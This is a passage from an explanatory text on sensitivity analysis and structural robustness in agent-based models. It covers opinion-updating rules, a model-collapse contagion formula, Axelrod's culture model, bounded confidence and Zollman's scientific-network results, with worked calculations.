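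The other output was how much people differed in the consistency of their own opinions across issues. Here σ was the most important input only under the first rule. Under the other two, σ hardly mattered and noise had most of the influence. Maciel and Martins explain that people who judge others by their own average opinion tend to keep their opinions close to that average, so mainly noise disturbs them. A modeller who had tried only one rule and one output would have missed this.

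They also plotted individual runs and found that σ had little effect above about 0.1, although its range went up to 0.5. Strong polarization appeared only with a single issue. They think this is probably an artifact of how they drew the initial opinions, because people who start out extreme on every issue become rarer as the number of issues grows.

*Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) also found that the importance of five model inputs depended on whether the output was inequality, income or the kind of game the agents played. The results also depended on the method of sensitivity analysis. When the output was how zero-sum the games were, Sobol' indices showed larger effects than PAWN did.

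### An analysis of a single formula

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, applied sensitivity analysis to the spread of AI-generated text. When developers train AI models on text from other models, quality and diversity can decline. Wang treats this like an epidemic that passes between datasets and models. Contaminated models add synthetic text to datasets, and contaminated datasets affect the models trained on them. Contamination spreads from a small start if the following number is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1:

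R₀ = √( βD · βM / ((γD + μD)(γM + μM)) )

Here β is the rate of contamination, γ the rate of clean-up and μ the rate at which old datasets or models disappear. D stands for data and M for models. Wang calculated R₀ for 7,168 combinations of inputs, and it was above 1 in 98.2% of them.

| Input | Range, per month | First-order index | Total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection and removal of contaminated data, γD | 0.02–0.25 | 0.272 | 0.324 |
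| Contamination of data, βD | 0.10–0.70 | 0.248 | 0.280 |
| Retraining of models on clean data, γM | 0.02–0.20 | 0.220 | 0.277 |
| Contamination of models, βM | 0.15–0.70 | 0.175 | 0.204 |
| Retirement of models, μM | 0.01–0.06 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| Obsolescence of data, μD | 0.01–0.05 | 0.014 | 0.022 |

Wang concludes that detecting synthetic text is the most effective intervention, but cautions that the ranking reflects the formula and the assumed ranges and is not a measurement. For example, swapping the two contamination rates, βD and βM, leaves R₀ unchanged, so apart from sampling error, their sensitivity indices differ only because one range starts at 0.10 and the other at 0.15.

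The ranking also depends on how one expresses the output. The logarithm of R₀ contains the same information, with the threshold at 0 instead of 1. With the same ranges, the total effect on the logarithm is about 0.31 for βD and 0.26 for γD, so detection drops to second place.

R₀ indicates whether contamination can spread, but not how far or how fast. For example, in the version of the model that Wang prefers, cleaned datasets can become contaminated again. The rate at which they lose their protection affects the course of the epidemic but doesn't appear in the formula for R₀, so its sensitivity index would be exactly 0.

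The formula also assumes that every model draws on every dataset equally. Wang compared the equations with an agent-based version on a network, and the two agreed closely when most models and datasets were connected (R² of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). When a fifth of the models had ten times as much traffic as the rest, R² fell to 0.29. In such a network, cleaning up after the busiest models might matter more than any average rate, but the indices can't show this because Wang calculated them from the formula, not the agent-based version.

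Wang's experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, support the assumption that contamination does harm, but they don't test the ranking either, because they didn't measure any of the six rates. After seven rounds of training on purely synthetic text, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, rose from 34 to 127. With half synthetic text, it rose only to 36. A stronger test of the ranking would repeat the sensitivity analysis on the network version, with the final share of contaminated data as the output and the pattern of connections as one of the inputs.

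## How can the updating rule itself be tested?

Varying a model's numbers cannot reveal that its updating rule is wrong, because every run uses the same rule. In the earlier formula Y = s · d, for example, neither susceptibility nor distance can be negative, so no run can show a person moving away from the AI, even if real people do.

Modelers can test the updating rule by treating it as another input, as in the protocol of Borgonovo and colleagues. For each run, the computer draws a rule from a list, just as it draws a value for s.

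### Three rules for one conversation

Suppose the list contains three rules, each with a probability of 1/3:

- Attraction: the person always moves towards the AI, by s · d.
- Cut-off: the person moves towards the AI by s · d if d is below 0.5, and otherwise stays put.
- Repulsion: the person moves towards the AI by s · d if d is below 0.5, and otherwise moves away by the same amount.

As before, s and d are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so each averages 1/2. Distances below 0.5 contribute 1/8 to the average of d, and larger distances contribute 3/8. The average shift is therefore 1/2 · (1/8 + 3/8) = 0.25 under attraction, 1/2 · 1/8 = 0.06 under the cut-off and 1/2 · (1/8 − 3/8) = −0.13 under repulsion.

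The variance of these three averages is 0.0234 and the variance of the shift over all runs is 0.0748, so the first-order index of the rule is 0.31. For the total effect, the modeller holds s and d fixed and changes only the rule. If d is below 0.5, all three rules give the same shift. If d is above 0.5, they give s · d, 0 and −s · d, which have a variance of (2/3)s²d². The average variance over all values of s and d is 0.0648, so the total effect is 0.0648 / 0.0748 = 0.87.

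| Input | First-order index | Total effect | First-order index with attraction only | Total effect with attraction only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | 0.31 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Susceptibility, s | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Distance, d | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Even if researchers measured susceptibility and distance perfectly, 87% of the variance would remain on average, because they would still not know the updating rule. They would not know whether the average person moves towards the AI or away from it. The first-order index of susceptibility falls from 0.43 to 0.02 because a more susceptible person moves further towards a distant AI under one rule and further away from it under another.

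The rules make different predictions only for people whose initial opinions are more than 0.5 from the AI's, so an experiment whose participants all roughly agreed with the AI could not distinguish the rules.

### Who chooses the list?

Someone has to choose the rules and their weights, and the calculation does not check either choice. The results depend on both:

| Weights of attraction, cut-off and repulsion | Average shift | First-order index of the rule | Total effect of the rule |
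| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third each | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

With the weights in the last row, the rule has the smallest total effect of the three inputs. Equal weights are no more neutral than others, because they depend on how finely the modeller divides the list of rules. If the modeller adds two trivial variants of attraction and weights all five rules equally, attraction gets 60% of the weight and the average shift rises from 0.06 to 0.14, even though there is no new evidence about people.

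The meaning of the weights also matters. If a third of the population follows each rule, 0.06 is a prediction of the average shift. If everyone follows the same rule and the modeller doesn't know which, the average shift is 0.25, 0.06 or −0.13, and reporting all three is more informative. The modeller can then also report how much weight a rule would need to change the conclusion. In this example, the overall average turns negative only if repulsion has more than one third of the weight, or more than two thirds if attraction has all the rest.

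Experiments can help set the weights given to different updating rules. *Polarization on Social Media* reports simulations in which the influence rule determined whether shielding users from foreign opinions increased or decreased polarization. It also reports an experiment that measured the opinions of people recruited on Facebook before and after they read arguments from different ideological positions. Participants moved towards the opinions they read, and how far they moved depended on how ideologically similar they thought the source was. There was weak evidence that they moved away, but only when the disagreement was very large. This would justify giving the repulsion rule less weight, or raising the distance at which repulsion starts.

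*Predicting Polarization Using Personality Traits* describes a survey experiment with 1,804 people in Germany that imitates a single updating step. Repeated averaging and the anchored rule give the same result after one step, so an experiment of this design cannot determine how to divide the weight between them.

### One theory, three programs

Modellers who use the same psychological theory may still write different updating rules. Muelder and Filatova (2018), in *One Theory*, tested this with the theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, people act on intentions that depend on their attitudes, social norms and how much control they think they have, but the theory has no formula for combining these three factors.

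Researchers simulated 5,800 homeowners in the Dutch municipality of Dalfsen deciding whether to install solar panels. Households considered comfort, how soon the panels would pay for themselves, how much carbon dioxide they would save, and how many neighbours had them. The researchers programmed the theory in three ways, one of their own and two based on earlier models, and used the same data for all three. Each simulation covered 30 half-years.

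They then added an influence that none of the three versions had included, which was that some households misjudge the payback time.

| Version | How perceived control enters | Final adoption | Final adoption with misjudged payback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muelder and Filatova's own | An affordability test with a random element, before the household compares its options | 91% | 91% |
| Based on Schwarz and Ernst | One of the considerations that the household weighs up | 75% | 77% |
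| Based on Rai and Robinson | A test of income against payback, before the household compares the panels' overall score with a threshold | 58% | 98% |

Results varied by less than one percentage point between repeated runs in nearly all these cases, so chance does not explain the gaps. The versions also have different implications for policy. In the third, giving everyone accurate information would cut adoption from 98% to 58%, while in the other two it would make almost no difference.

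Much of the effect of "information", the jump to 98%, may be an artifact of repeated random draws. Muelder and Filatova suggest that misjudgements made households too optimistic on average, but they also note that the random errors make the third version's income test resemble the random test in their own version. A household that fails a fixed test keeps failing it unless its circumstances change, but a test with a random element gives it a new chance every half-year. If the chance of passing were 10% each time, 96% of households would pass at least once in 30 attempts.

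The three adoption rates also don't isolate the effect of the program's structure. Changing one threshold in the third version altered its results by almost 97%, while similar changes in the other versions altered theirs by at most 14% and 25%. The third version's 58% adoption rate may be due as much to the value of that threshold as to how the program combines the parts of the theory.

Opinion modellers can interpret "people discount views far from their own" as a sharp cut-off in influence, a gradual decline or a tendency to avoid people who disagree.

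### Rules that agree until conditions change

*Implications of Behavioral Rules in Agent-based Macroeconomics* (Dawid, Delli Gatti and colleagues, 2024) compares the rules by which firms set prices and output in four families of economic models. To make the comparison fair, it tests each rule in the same simulation of the Austrian economy.

They first wrote a general formula for a firm's markup, the amount it adds to its costs as a share of those costs. The markup can respond to the firm's market share, competitors' prices, unmet demand and costs. Each influence has a factor of the form 1 + δg, where g is a growth rate and δ is a switch that is 1 to include the influence and 0 to remove it. The markup is multiplied by each factor except the one for costs, which divides it. Each family's rule corresponds to a different setting of the switches.

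For example, suppose a firm has costs of 100 per item and charges 120. If its costs rise to 110 and nothing else changes, it will charge between 120 and 132, depending on the rule:

| Family | New price | Effect of higher government spending | Effect of higher import prices on output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CANVAS | 132 | Output and prices rise | Moderate fall |
| CATS | 120 | Output and prices rise | Slight fall |
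| Eurace@Unibi | 130 | Output rises most, prices hardly change | Large fall |
| Schumpeter meeting Keynes | 132 | Output rises strongly, prices hardly change | Large fall |

The last two columns give the simulated effects of a permanent 10% increase in government spending or import prices. Before introducing these shocks, Dawid and colleagues used each rule to forecast Austrian growth and inflation from 2017 to 2019. The forecasts were broadly similar, although CATS and Schumpeter meeting Keynes did somewhat worse over short horizons. Comparing forecasts for these calm years would therefore have given little indication of how much the rules differ under a shock.

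The team cautions that it used the rules outside their original models. In the original versions of the last two families, wages rise when workers are scarce, so higher government spending would probably cause some inflation.

Several updating rules might fit opinion data from before AI assistants existed equally well, but predict different outcomes once millions of people talk to the same assistant every day.

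Another comparison shows how much a rule's effect can depend on the rest of the model. In *Increasing behavioral richness and managing structural uncertainty in social-ecological system agent-based models*, Magliocca, Pathak and colleagues (2024) simulated farmers in Alabama under five decision rules, from random choice to strong concern about risk. They combined these with three kinds of social network and three sets of prices and weather, and ran each combination 30 times. The share of farmers who gave up farming ranged from zero to almost 90%. When prices fluctuated and all farmers used a risk-based rule, the share was 89.5%, 47.0% or 12.4%, depending on the network.

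In a further version, farmers could switch between rules according to how well each had worked. This version was consistently among the best at reproducing how much land farmers planted. Among the single rules, satisficing (settling for a result that is good enough) fitted best at first, but rules based on profit and risk fitted better after prices or rainfall fell. Weighting the rules by their fit to the early years would therefore have favoured rules that fitted less well later.

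The mixed version did less well at predicting which land farmers would irrigate. It was right about 91.4% of the 2,172 plots, but only 40 were irrigated in the comparison data. It identified five of these and wrongly predicted irrigation on 152 other plots. Predicting no irrigation anywhere would have been right for 98% of the plots. Magliocca and colleagues still prefer the mixed version because it represents behaviour more realistically, and they note that the comparison data probably underreport irrigation. This is a reason to keep studying the mixed version, but the irrigation test doesn't support preferring it.

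### One formula for many rules

A general formula can also turn the choice of opinion rule into a number. The three rules in the earlier example are special cases of

Y = s · d if d is below 0.5, and Y = c · s · d otherwise

Here c is 1 for attraction, 0 for the cut-off and −1 for repulsion, and it can also take values in between. At c = 0.5, for instance, distant views attract people half as strongly as at c = 1. The average shift is (1 + 3c)/16, which is negative when c is below −1/3. An AI therefore drives people away on average only if the push from distant views is more than a third as strong as the pull would have been. This boundary was not visible from the list of three rules, and an experiment could try to measure which side of it people fall on.

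In *Individual attitude change and societal dynamics*, Lorenz, Neumann and Schröder (2021) applied this approach to theories from psychology. Their model covers several theories of persuasion, including source credibility and motivated cognition, in which people's existing attitudes affect how they receive a message. Because the theories share one model, differences between the simulated societies are easier to trace to the theories. The theories produced different characteristic patterns across the population, and two theories, assimilation and contagion, were central to consensus.

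Under assimilation, a person moves towards the position in a message. Contagion is the directional updating described earlier, in which a message pushes people further towards its side of the scale. A simple formula includes both:

x(t+1) = x(t) + s (m − ρ x(t))

Opinions x and messages m range from −1 to +1, and ρ is 1 for assimilation and 0 for contagion. Suppose someone at −0.6 with susceptibility 0.5 hears a message at −0.2. They move to −0.4 under assimilation and to −0.7 under contagion. If they keep hearing the message, they settle at m/ρ, or at the end of the scale if they reach it first. They therefore settle at −0.2 when ρ is 1, at −0.4 when ρ is 0.5, and at −1 when ρ is 0.2 or less. A modeller who tested only ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 would not find out how much assimilation it takes to prevent extremism.

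A general formula still includes only the rules its author thought of. For example, neither of these formulas can represent a person who remains anchored to their first opinion.

### Inputs that exist under only one rule

Changing the updating rule can make other inputs meaningless. Switching from a bounded confidence model to repeated averaging, for example, removes the confidence threshold ε. CoMSES Net's *A data-informed bounded-confidence opinion dynamics model* replaces the usual rule with one that is based on experimental data and does not use the agents' uncertainties.

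In the three-rule example, suppose the distance at which the rules diverge is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, instead of being fixed at 0.5. This distance has a total effect of 0.80 under the cut-off rule, 0.64 under repulsion and 0 under attraction, which doesn't use it. When the analysis includes all three rules, its total effect is 0.36. A modeller who saw only the last figure might underestimate how much the distance matters if people do have a cut-off.

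Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model*, developed a method for such nested inputs. Their simulation has 14 inputs that describe how a farmer grows winter wheat. One is how many times the farmer applies fertiliser, from zero to three. The date and dose of the third application exist only if the farmer makes three. Standard methods need a value for every input in every run, and the team argues that filling the gaps with invented values biases the results.

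The method first uses a machine-learning model to remove inputs that hardly matter, which keeps the number of possible interactions manageable. It then compares runs in pairs and measures how strongly similar inputs are associated with similar outputs. If neither farmer in a pair makes a third application, the two count as identical in that respect. If only one does, they count as maximally different. If both do, the method compares their dates and doses.

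The team ran 5,000 combinations of inputs and calculated each dose's share of the overall dependence between inputs and wheat yield. They then corrected for how often each dose existed. A quarter of the runs had a third dose, so only about one in 16 pairs of runs had it in both. The correction therefore multiplies the third dose's share by 16, then rescales all the shares to add up to 100%.

| Fertiliser dose | Runs in which it exists | Share over all runs | Share after correction |
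| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 75% | 19.0% | 6.6% |
| Second | 50% | 20.6% | 16.1% |
| Third | 25% | 8.7% | 28.0% |

The correction moves the third dose from last place to first. The uncorrected share indicates how much the dose matters across all farming plans, while the corrected share indicates how much it matters to farmers who apply it. The correction also increases sampling error, most of all for inputs that rarely exist.

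Pianet and colleagues consider Sobol' indices unsuitable for nested inputs. This objection is stronger for their farm model, where the dates must be in order and the inputs therefore depend on one another, than for a short list of opinion rules. In the three-rule example, the modeller can draw a cut-off distance for every run and ignore it when the rule is attraction. The inputs then remain independent and the Sobol' indices are valid, although the modeller should also calculate them separately for each rule.

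### Letting the computer change the rules

A list of three or four rules covers only a few of the possibilities. Structural calibration automates the search for a rule by changing a model's procedures, and sometimes its parameter values too, until the output fits data.

*Structural Sculpting* (Schubotz, Chappin and Scholz, 2025) applies a search program to a model of how solar panels spread. In each time step, the original model runs 20 procedures in a fixed order, such as updating what households know about the panels and arranging random encounters between households. The program adds, removes or swaps procedures, runs the altered model and compares its adoption curve with data from the 12 Dutch provinces for 2012 to 2019. There are more than 10²⁰ possible structures.

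Of 20,000 runs, only 444 produced a curve that changed over time. Nearly 60% of these fitted all 12 provinces well enough to pass the team's cut-off. The researchers then selected three well-fitting structures that were as different from one another as possible. Turning one into another took 14 changes, and one of the three had no random encounters.

Very different rules can therefore fit the same data, but this test was lenient. Each province had only eight yearly values, and the model's time steps did not correspond to a fixed period, so the program could stretch or compress a curve to match. The cut-off was also relative, excluding structures whose errors were much larger than the others'. The team kept all numerical parameters fixed and ran each structure only twice. Some structures produced a changing curve in one run and a flat line in the other.

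Schubotz and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of the method and draw no firm conclusions about solar panels. They warn that a structure may fit well and still make no sense, so experts have to judge whether it is plausible. Requiring a model to match several patterns at once, such as the adoption curve and who adopts first, would rule out more structures.

### Searching for a counterexample

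A search algorithm can also look for settings that make a model's conclusions fail. Miller (1998) proposed this approach in *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*. He demonstrated it on World3, a simulation of global population, industry and resources, and found that it could uncover small but powerful nonlinear effects.

The modeller first expresses the conclusion as a number. Take the earlier claim that sharing an AI at 0.8 brings users at 0.2 and 0.6 closer together. Under the anchored rule, the final gap between them is

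0.4 + 0.2 s₂ − 0.6 s₁

where s₁ is the susceptibility of the user at 0.2 and s₂ that of the user at 0.6. The claim fails if the gap exceeds its starting value of 0.4.

The search starts with both susceptibilities at 0.1, where the gap is 0.36. At each step, it tries changing each susceptibility by 0.05 in either direction and keeps the change that widens the gap most. The first step lowers s₁ to 0.05, which widens the gap to 0.39. The second lowers s₁ to zero, which widens the gap to 0.42 and produces a counterexample. It follows from the formula that the claim fails whenever the nearer user is more than three times as susceptible as the other.

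Random sampling would also have found this, because the claim fails for a sixth of all combinations if both susceptibilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A directed search is more useful when failures are rare. If a conclusion fails only when ten independent inputs are all in the top fifth of their ranges, random sampling will find a failure about once in ten million runs. A directed search can find one much faster if each step moves the output closer to failure.

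A counterexample doesn't show how likely a failure is, and the search may find settings that no real population would have. The modeller should restrict the search to plausible values and repeat any counterexample with new random seeds, because the algorithm may have selected a run that contradicted the conclusion by chance. If the search finds no counterexample, the conclusion may still fail at settings that were not tested.

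A harder test of an updating rule would combine this search with structural calibration. The computer would look for a plausible rule that fits the data as well as the original but reverses the conclusion. If it found one, the data could not support the conclusion without further evidence about which rule people follow.

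## Which famous results of social influence models survived changes of assumption?

Critics of three well-known models rebuilt them, changed one or two assumptions and checked whether the original result still held. Two of the models explain how disagreement can last among people who influence one another. In the third, simulated scientists find the truth more often when they communicate less.

### Axelrod's model of culture

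In 1997 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a model in which neighbours grow alike while the society as a whole can stay diverse. Every agent has a fixed place on a grid and a culture, which is a list of features such as language, religion and taste in music. The computer randomly assigns each feature one of several possible traits. At each step it picks two neighbours, who interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which their traits match. If they interact, one copies a trait from the other.

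Suppose there are five features with 15 possible traits each. Neighbours who agree on two features interact with probability 0.4. When they do, one copies a trait from the other, so they agree on three features and the probability rises to 0.6. Neighbours who agree on nothing never interact. At the start, 71% of neighbouring pairs are in this position, though many later come to share a trait because one of them copies somebody else. Change stops once all neighbours are either identical or completely different, which can leave several regions, each with a single culture.

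Axelrod was troubled that small populations in his model stayed diverse while large ones ended up with a single culture, because one would expect large societies to be more varied than isolated villages. Flache and Macy (2008), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, explain that a larger population takes longer to settle, which leaves more time for chance similarities to dissolve the borders between regions.

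Axelrod also suggested adding cultural drift, the occasional spontaneous change of a trait. In *Global culture* (2003), Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues let 10,000 agents settle, changed one trait of one agent at random, let the population settle again, and repeated this many times. The largest region grew until every agent had the same culture.

A random change can let one culture spread into another's region if it gives two agents on either side of the border a trait in common. Those agents now have a small chance of interacting, and each interaction makes the next more likely. For agents in a line, Klemm and colleagues proved that interactions never reduce the total number of traits that neighbours share, because an agent who copies a trait gains one in common with one neighbour and loses at most one with the other. Separate regions therefore last only until a random change lets agents across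 a border interact, while a uniform population becomes uniform again after any single change.

Frequent changes have the opposite effect. In a uniform population of N agents, a new trait takes about N ln N steps on average to die out or take over, so new traits accumulate if they appear faster than that. The population has one culture when the noise rate is below roughly 1/(N ln N) per step, and many cultures that keep changing when it is above. This threshold is 0.002 for 100 agents, 0.00001 for 10,000 and 0.00000007 for a million, so almost any noise is enough to preserve diversity in a very large population.

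Axelrod described local agreement alongside global diversity, but when noise was added to his model, the two occurred together only in a narrow, intermediate range of noise rates. Flache and Macy ran the model with 10,000 agents and found that the largest cultural region held 91% of the population at a noise rate of 0.00001, 44% at 0.00005, and about four agents at 0.0002. At the highest of these rates the population was still diverse, but neighbours might no longer agree.

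Klemm and colleagues also dropped one of Axelrod's basic premises, that similar people interact more often. When traits could change at random, the size of the largest region still depended in the same way on the population and the rate of these random changes.

The review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) raises the question of what minimal change would preserve the transition between uniformity and diversity in Axelrod's model when noise is present. Flache and Macy changed the model so that several neighbours can influence an agent at once. Each neighbour joins the influencing group with a probability equal to its similarity to the agent. The agent then picks a feature on which it differs from at least one group member and adopts the group's most common trait, but keeps its current trait if that ties for most common.

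Suppose three of a person's four neighbours share all five of their cultural features, and the fourth, who lives across a border, shares only one. Under Axelrod's rule, the person has a 1 in 20 chance of copying the fourth neighbour at each turn (a 1/4 chance of meeting them times a 1/5 chance of interacting). Under Flache and Macy's rule, the other three neighbours always outvote the fourth.

Flache and Macy made the test harder by letting agents misjudge who is similar to them, at the same rate as traits change at random. Even then, the outsider could win only if errors removed all three like-minded neighbours at once, which happens one time in a billion at an error rate of 0.001.

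The table shows how much of the population the largest region contained under their rule, when each agent had up to 84 neighbours.

| Population | No noise | Noise rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 57% | Diversity below about 0.001, around 95% above it |
| 1,024 | 16% | 14% to 33% |
| 10,000 | 2.2% | 2.3% to 6.1% |

Diversity now increases with population size, as Axelrod had expected, and the larger populations stay diverse across noise levels that differ by a factor of up to ten thousand. More noise makes the regions larger, because errors about similarity occasionally merge two regions, while neighbours soon vote down any individual who deviates.

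Flache and Macy concede that the process may be moving slowly towards a single culture, so the repair may not be permanent. When they ran the simulations ten times longer at a noise rate of 0.001, the largest region grew from 82% to 94% of the population of 100, and from 19% to 20% of the population of 1,024.

The repair also assumes that traits are categories, such as religions, with no degrees of similarity. Flache and Macy had earlier found that Axelrod's model always ends in a single culture if even one feature is a matter of degree, such as the normal age of marriage. They left open whether influence from several neighbours solves this problem too. *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model* (2025) represents every trait as a number between 0 and 1 and adds a similarity threshold. With noise, large populations in this model stay fragmented.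 Diversity is therefore possible with graded traits, but the cultural regions never settle, as in the diversity that Klemm and colleagues found.

### Clusters under bounded confidence

Bounded confidence also preserves disagreement by ruling out influence between people whose opinions differ too much. Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016), in *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, tested how strict this rule has to be. They simulated 1,000 agents under Hegselmann and Krause's version, in which agents average all opinions within ε of their own. With ε below 0.23, the population split into lasting clusters.

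They then gave each agent a 0.001 probability of also taking into account any given agent outside the bound. The clusters merged, and the population reached consensus even when ε was very small.

A rough calculation shows why such a small probability is enough. Suppose 500 people are at 0.25 and 500 at 0.75, with ε = 0.15. At each step, a person listens to the 500 people in their own cluster and, on average, to half a person from the other. This moves them about a thousandth of the distance between the clusters. The other cluster moves just as far in the opposite direction, and nothing pushes the two apart again, so the distance shrinks by about 0.2% per step. After about 600 steps it has fallen from 0.5 to ε, and the clusters merge.

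Replacing the cut-off with a gradual decline in influence has the same result. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues tried curves in which the probability of listening falls smoothly with the distance between opinions and reaches zero only for people at opposite ends of the scale. Some populations still looked divided after 5,000 steps. They suspected this was an artifact of the short runs and of the computer's rounding of very small numbers, so they ran 20 such populations without a time limit. All 20 reached consensus, after about 30,000 steps on average.

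The clusters returned when the team added another kind of randomness. At each step, every agent had a 10% chance of replacing its opinion with one drawn at random from the whole scale. This could represent staff turnover in an organization, where a newcomer's views are unrelated to their predecessor's. Clusters lose members this way, but agents with new opinions soon join a cluster, and if one cluster disappears another forms. Clusters appeared even in populations that started in complete agreement, so they are not just remnants of the initial opinions. The same kind of randomness also produces clusters in Deffuant's version, in which agents meet in pairs.

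Opinion clusters persist only if the randomness is of the right kind and occurs at a suitable rate. When half the agents changed their opinions at random at each step, influence was too weak to form stable clusters. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues also cite earlier work by Mäs in which agents' opinions shifted randomly by small amounts. Whole clusters then drifted along the opinion scale until they met and merged, eventually producing consensus.

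The repaired result also has a different meaning, because the camps last but their members keep changing. In the original model, people stay in their camps forever. With a 10% chance of replacement at each step, an agent's opinion develops for only ten steps on average before restarting from a different position. If a step represented a month, the organization would have to replace its staff more than once a year.

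### Meeting in pairs or hearing everyone

Even with a strict cut-off, the value of ε needed for consensus depends on how people meet. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues found consensus above 0.23. For Deffuant's version, Eli Ben-Naim, Paul Krapivsky and Sidney Redner calculated in 2003 that one large central cluster replaces two once ε reaches about 0.27. Small groups remain near both ends of the scale until ε reaches 0.5.

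The stragglers arise because agents meet in pairs. Suppose ε is 0.3 and opinions start out evenly spread from 0 to 1. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, an agent at 0 averages all opinions up to 0.3 and moves to 0.15. At the next step it moves to 0.275, which brings the middle of the scale within reach. In Deffuant's version, the agent at 0 moves only when it meets someone within 0.3. If that takes too long, the others will have moved towards the centre and nobody will be left within range.

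A confidence bound (ε) of 0.25 leads to consensus if people hear everyone at once, but to two large camps if they meet in pairs. Predicting which outcome will occur therefore requires evidence about how people communicate, even if an experiment has measured their confidence bound very precisely.

### Scientists who communicate less

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulates scientists who choose between an established treatment and a new one. They know how well the established treatment works, so only tests of the new one provide information. Each scientist uses whichever treatment seems better, then updates their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, using their own results and those of the colleagues they communicate with.

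Zollman illustrates the danger with four researchers who give a new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better. The two who give it more than a 50% chance test it. The treatment is better, but both get mildly misleading results, which has a probability of 16% in his example. If everyone sees both results, the most hopeful researcher's confidence falls to 46%, so nobody tests the treatment again and the mistake can't be discovered. If that researcher had seen only her own result, her confidence would have fallen only to 56% and she would have continued testing.

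Zollman's simulations compared a circle, in which each scientist hears from two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone. Scientists in the circle found the better treatment more often in groups of every size he tried, up to about ten, but took much longer. Among all possible networks of up to six scientists, those with fewer connections also tended to be more reliable. Zollman wrote that the ranking of the networks stayed the same however much the treatments differed.

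*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested the circle's advantage over a much wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each. In the settings Zollman later published, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and scientists in groups of ten test their preferred treatment 1,000 times per round. When the new treatment's success rate rose to 51%, the circle's advantage fell below 2 percentage points, and at 52.5% and above it was zero.

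Preventing misleading results from spreading helps little when such results are rare. If the better treatment succeeds 50.1% of the time, about 46% of batches of 1,000 tests contain fewer than 500 successes and so count as evidence against it. That share falls to about 25% at a success rate of 51% and about 5% at 52.5%.

Larger groups also gather enough data to correct early mistakes. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 50.1%, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the circle in 100%. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the circle took 1,977. Smaller batches strengthened the effect because scientists then revised their beliefs more often based on a few unlucky results.

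The Zollman effect, as Rosenstock and colleagues named it, thus occurs only when research is difficult, with few scientists, little data per round and nearly equal theories. They never found the effect reversed, so Zollman may be right about which networks perform better even where the difference is too small to detect. But they doubt that restricting communication is the best remedy when data are scarce. Scientists could instead require more evidence before abandoning a theory and still see everyone's results.

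Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, kept the research difficult but changed Zollman's idealizations. They summarize the changes in a companion paper, *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*. In their model, the better theory becomes more successful as scientists develop it, and the worse one less so. Everyone therefore finds the truth eventually, and they measured how long this took instead of how often it happened.

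They then tested two rules that made the scientists more cautious. Under one, a scientist switched theories only after the rival had looked better for ten rounds. Under the other, a rival counted as better only if its estimated success rate was at least 0.1 higher. Either rule alone removed the circle's advantage, and in some cases the complete network did better. With neither rule, the circle still did better, so the new measure of success cannot have overturned the result.

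Frey and Šešelja also tested Zollman's historical example. In the 1950s a large study wrongly reported that there were no bacteria in the human stomach, and for about 30 years doctors gave up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Zollman had suggested that the study circulated too widely. Frey and Šešelja selected the simulation runs in which scientists agreed on the wrong theory for less than a third of the time, as they did in the history of ulcer research. Of about 310,000 runs for each network, 21,705 met this condition with the circle and 1,802 with the complete network. This makes wide circulation a less likely explanation, although the test matches a century of medicine only loosely, on a single ratio. Frey and Šešelja regard the test as a first step.

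Zollman's broader claim has held up better. He argued in 2010 that a community needs transient diversity, meaning that scientists pursue several theories long enough to avoid dropping the best one too early. Rosenstock and colleagues found that this holds in all the models they discuss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) lists several models that preserve diversity by means other than limited communication, such as caution or occasional tests of the rival theory. In these models, well-connected communities can do better than sparse ones.

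Whether communication helps also depends on what scientists communicate. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) compared three kinds of communication in one simulation of ten agents. Sharing evidence or averaging beliefs generally made groups more accurate than working alone, while reporting only whether one believed the hypothesis made them less accurate. But these agents collect new evidence every round, whatever they believe, so they can't stop testing the better treatment, as a community can in Zollman's model. The results therefore do not contradict Zollman's model, but show that sharing evidence does harm only when it can lead a community to stop testing the better treatment.

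### When a small probability replaces zero

Adding noise weakened these results more than any other change of assumption. Softening the cut-off in bounded confidence models is also a form of noise, because people then occasionally listen to someone they would normally ignore. In both Axelrod's model and bounded confidence models, disagreement lasted because the probability of influence between certain people was exactly zero. If that probability is positive, however small, separated groups can merge, and given unlimited time they will, unless something else keeps forming new groups.

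Zollman's result also depends on a probability being zero, because scientists in his model never test a treatment they think is worse. But the result weakens more gradually as that probability rises. Rosenstock and colleagues examined a related model in which scientists sometimes try the option they consider inferior. The circle still did better than the complete network when they did this 5% of the time, but the complete network did better at 35%. By contrast, a probability of 0.001 was enough to eliminate the clusters under bounded confidence.

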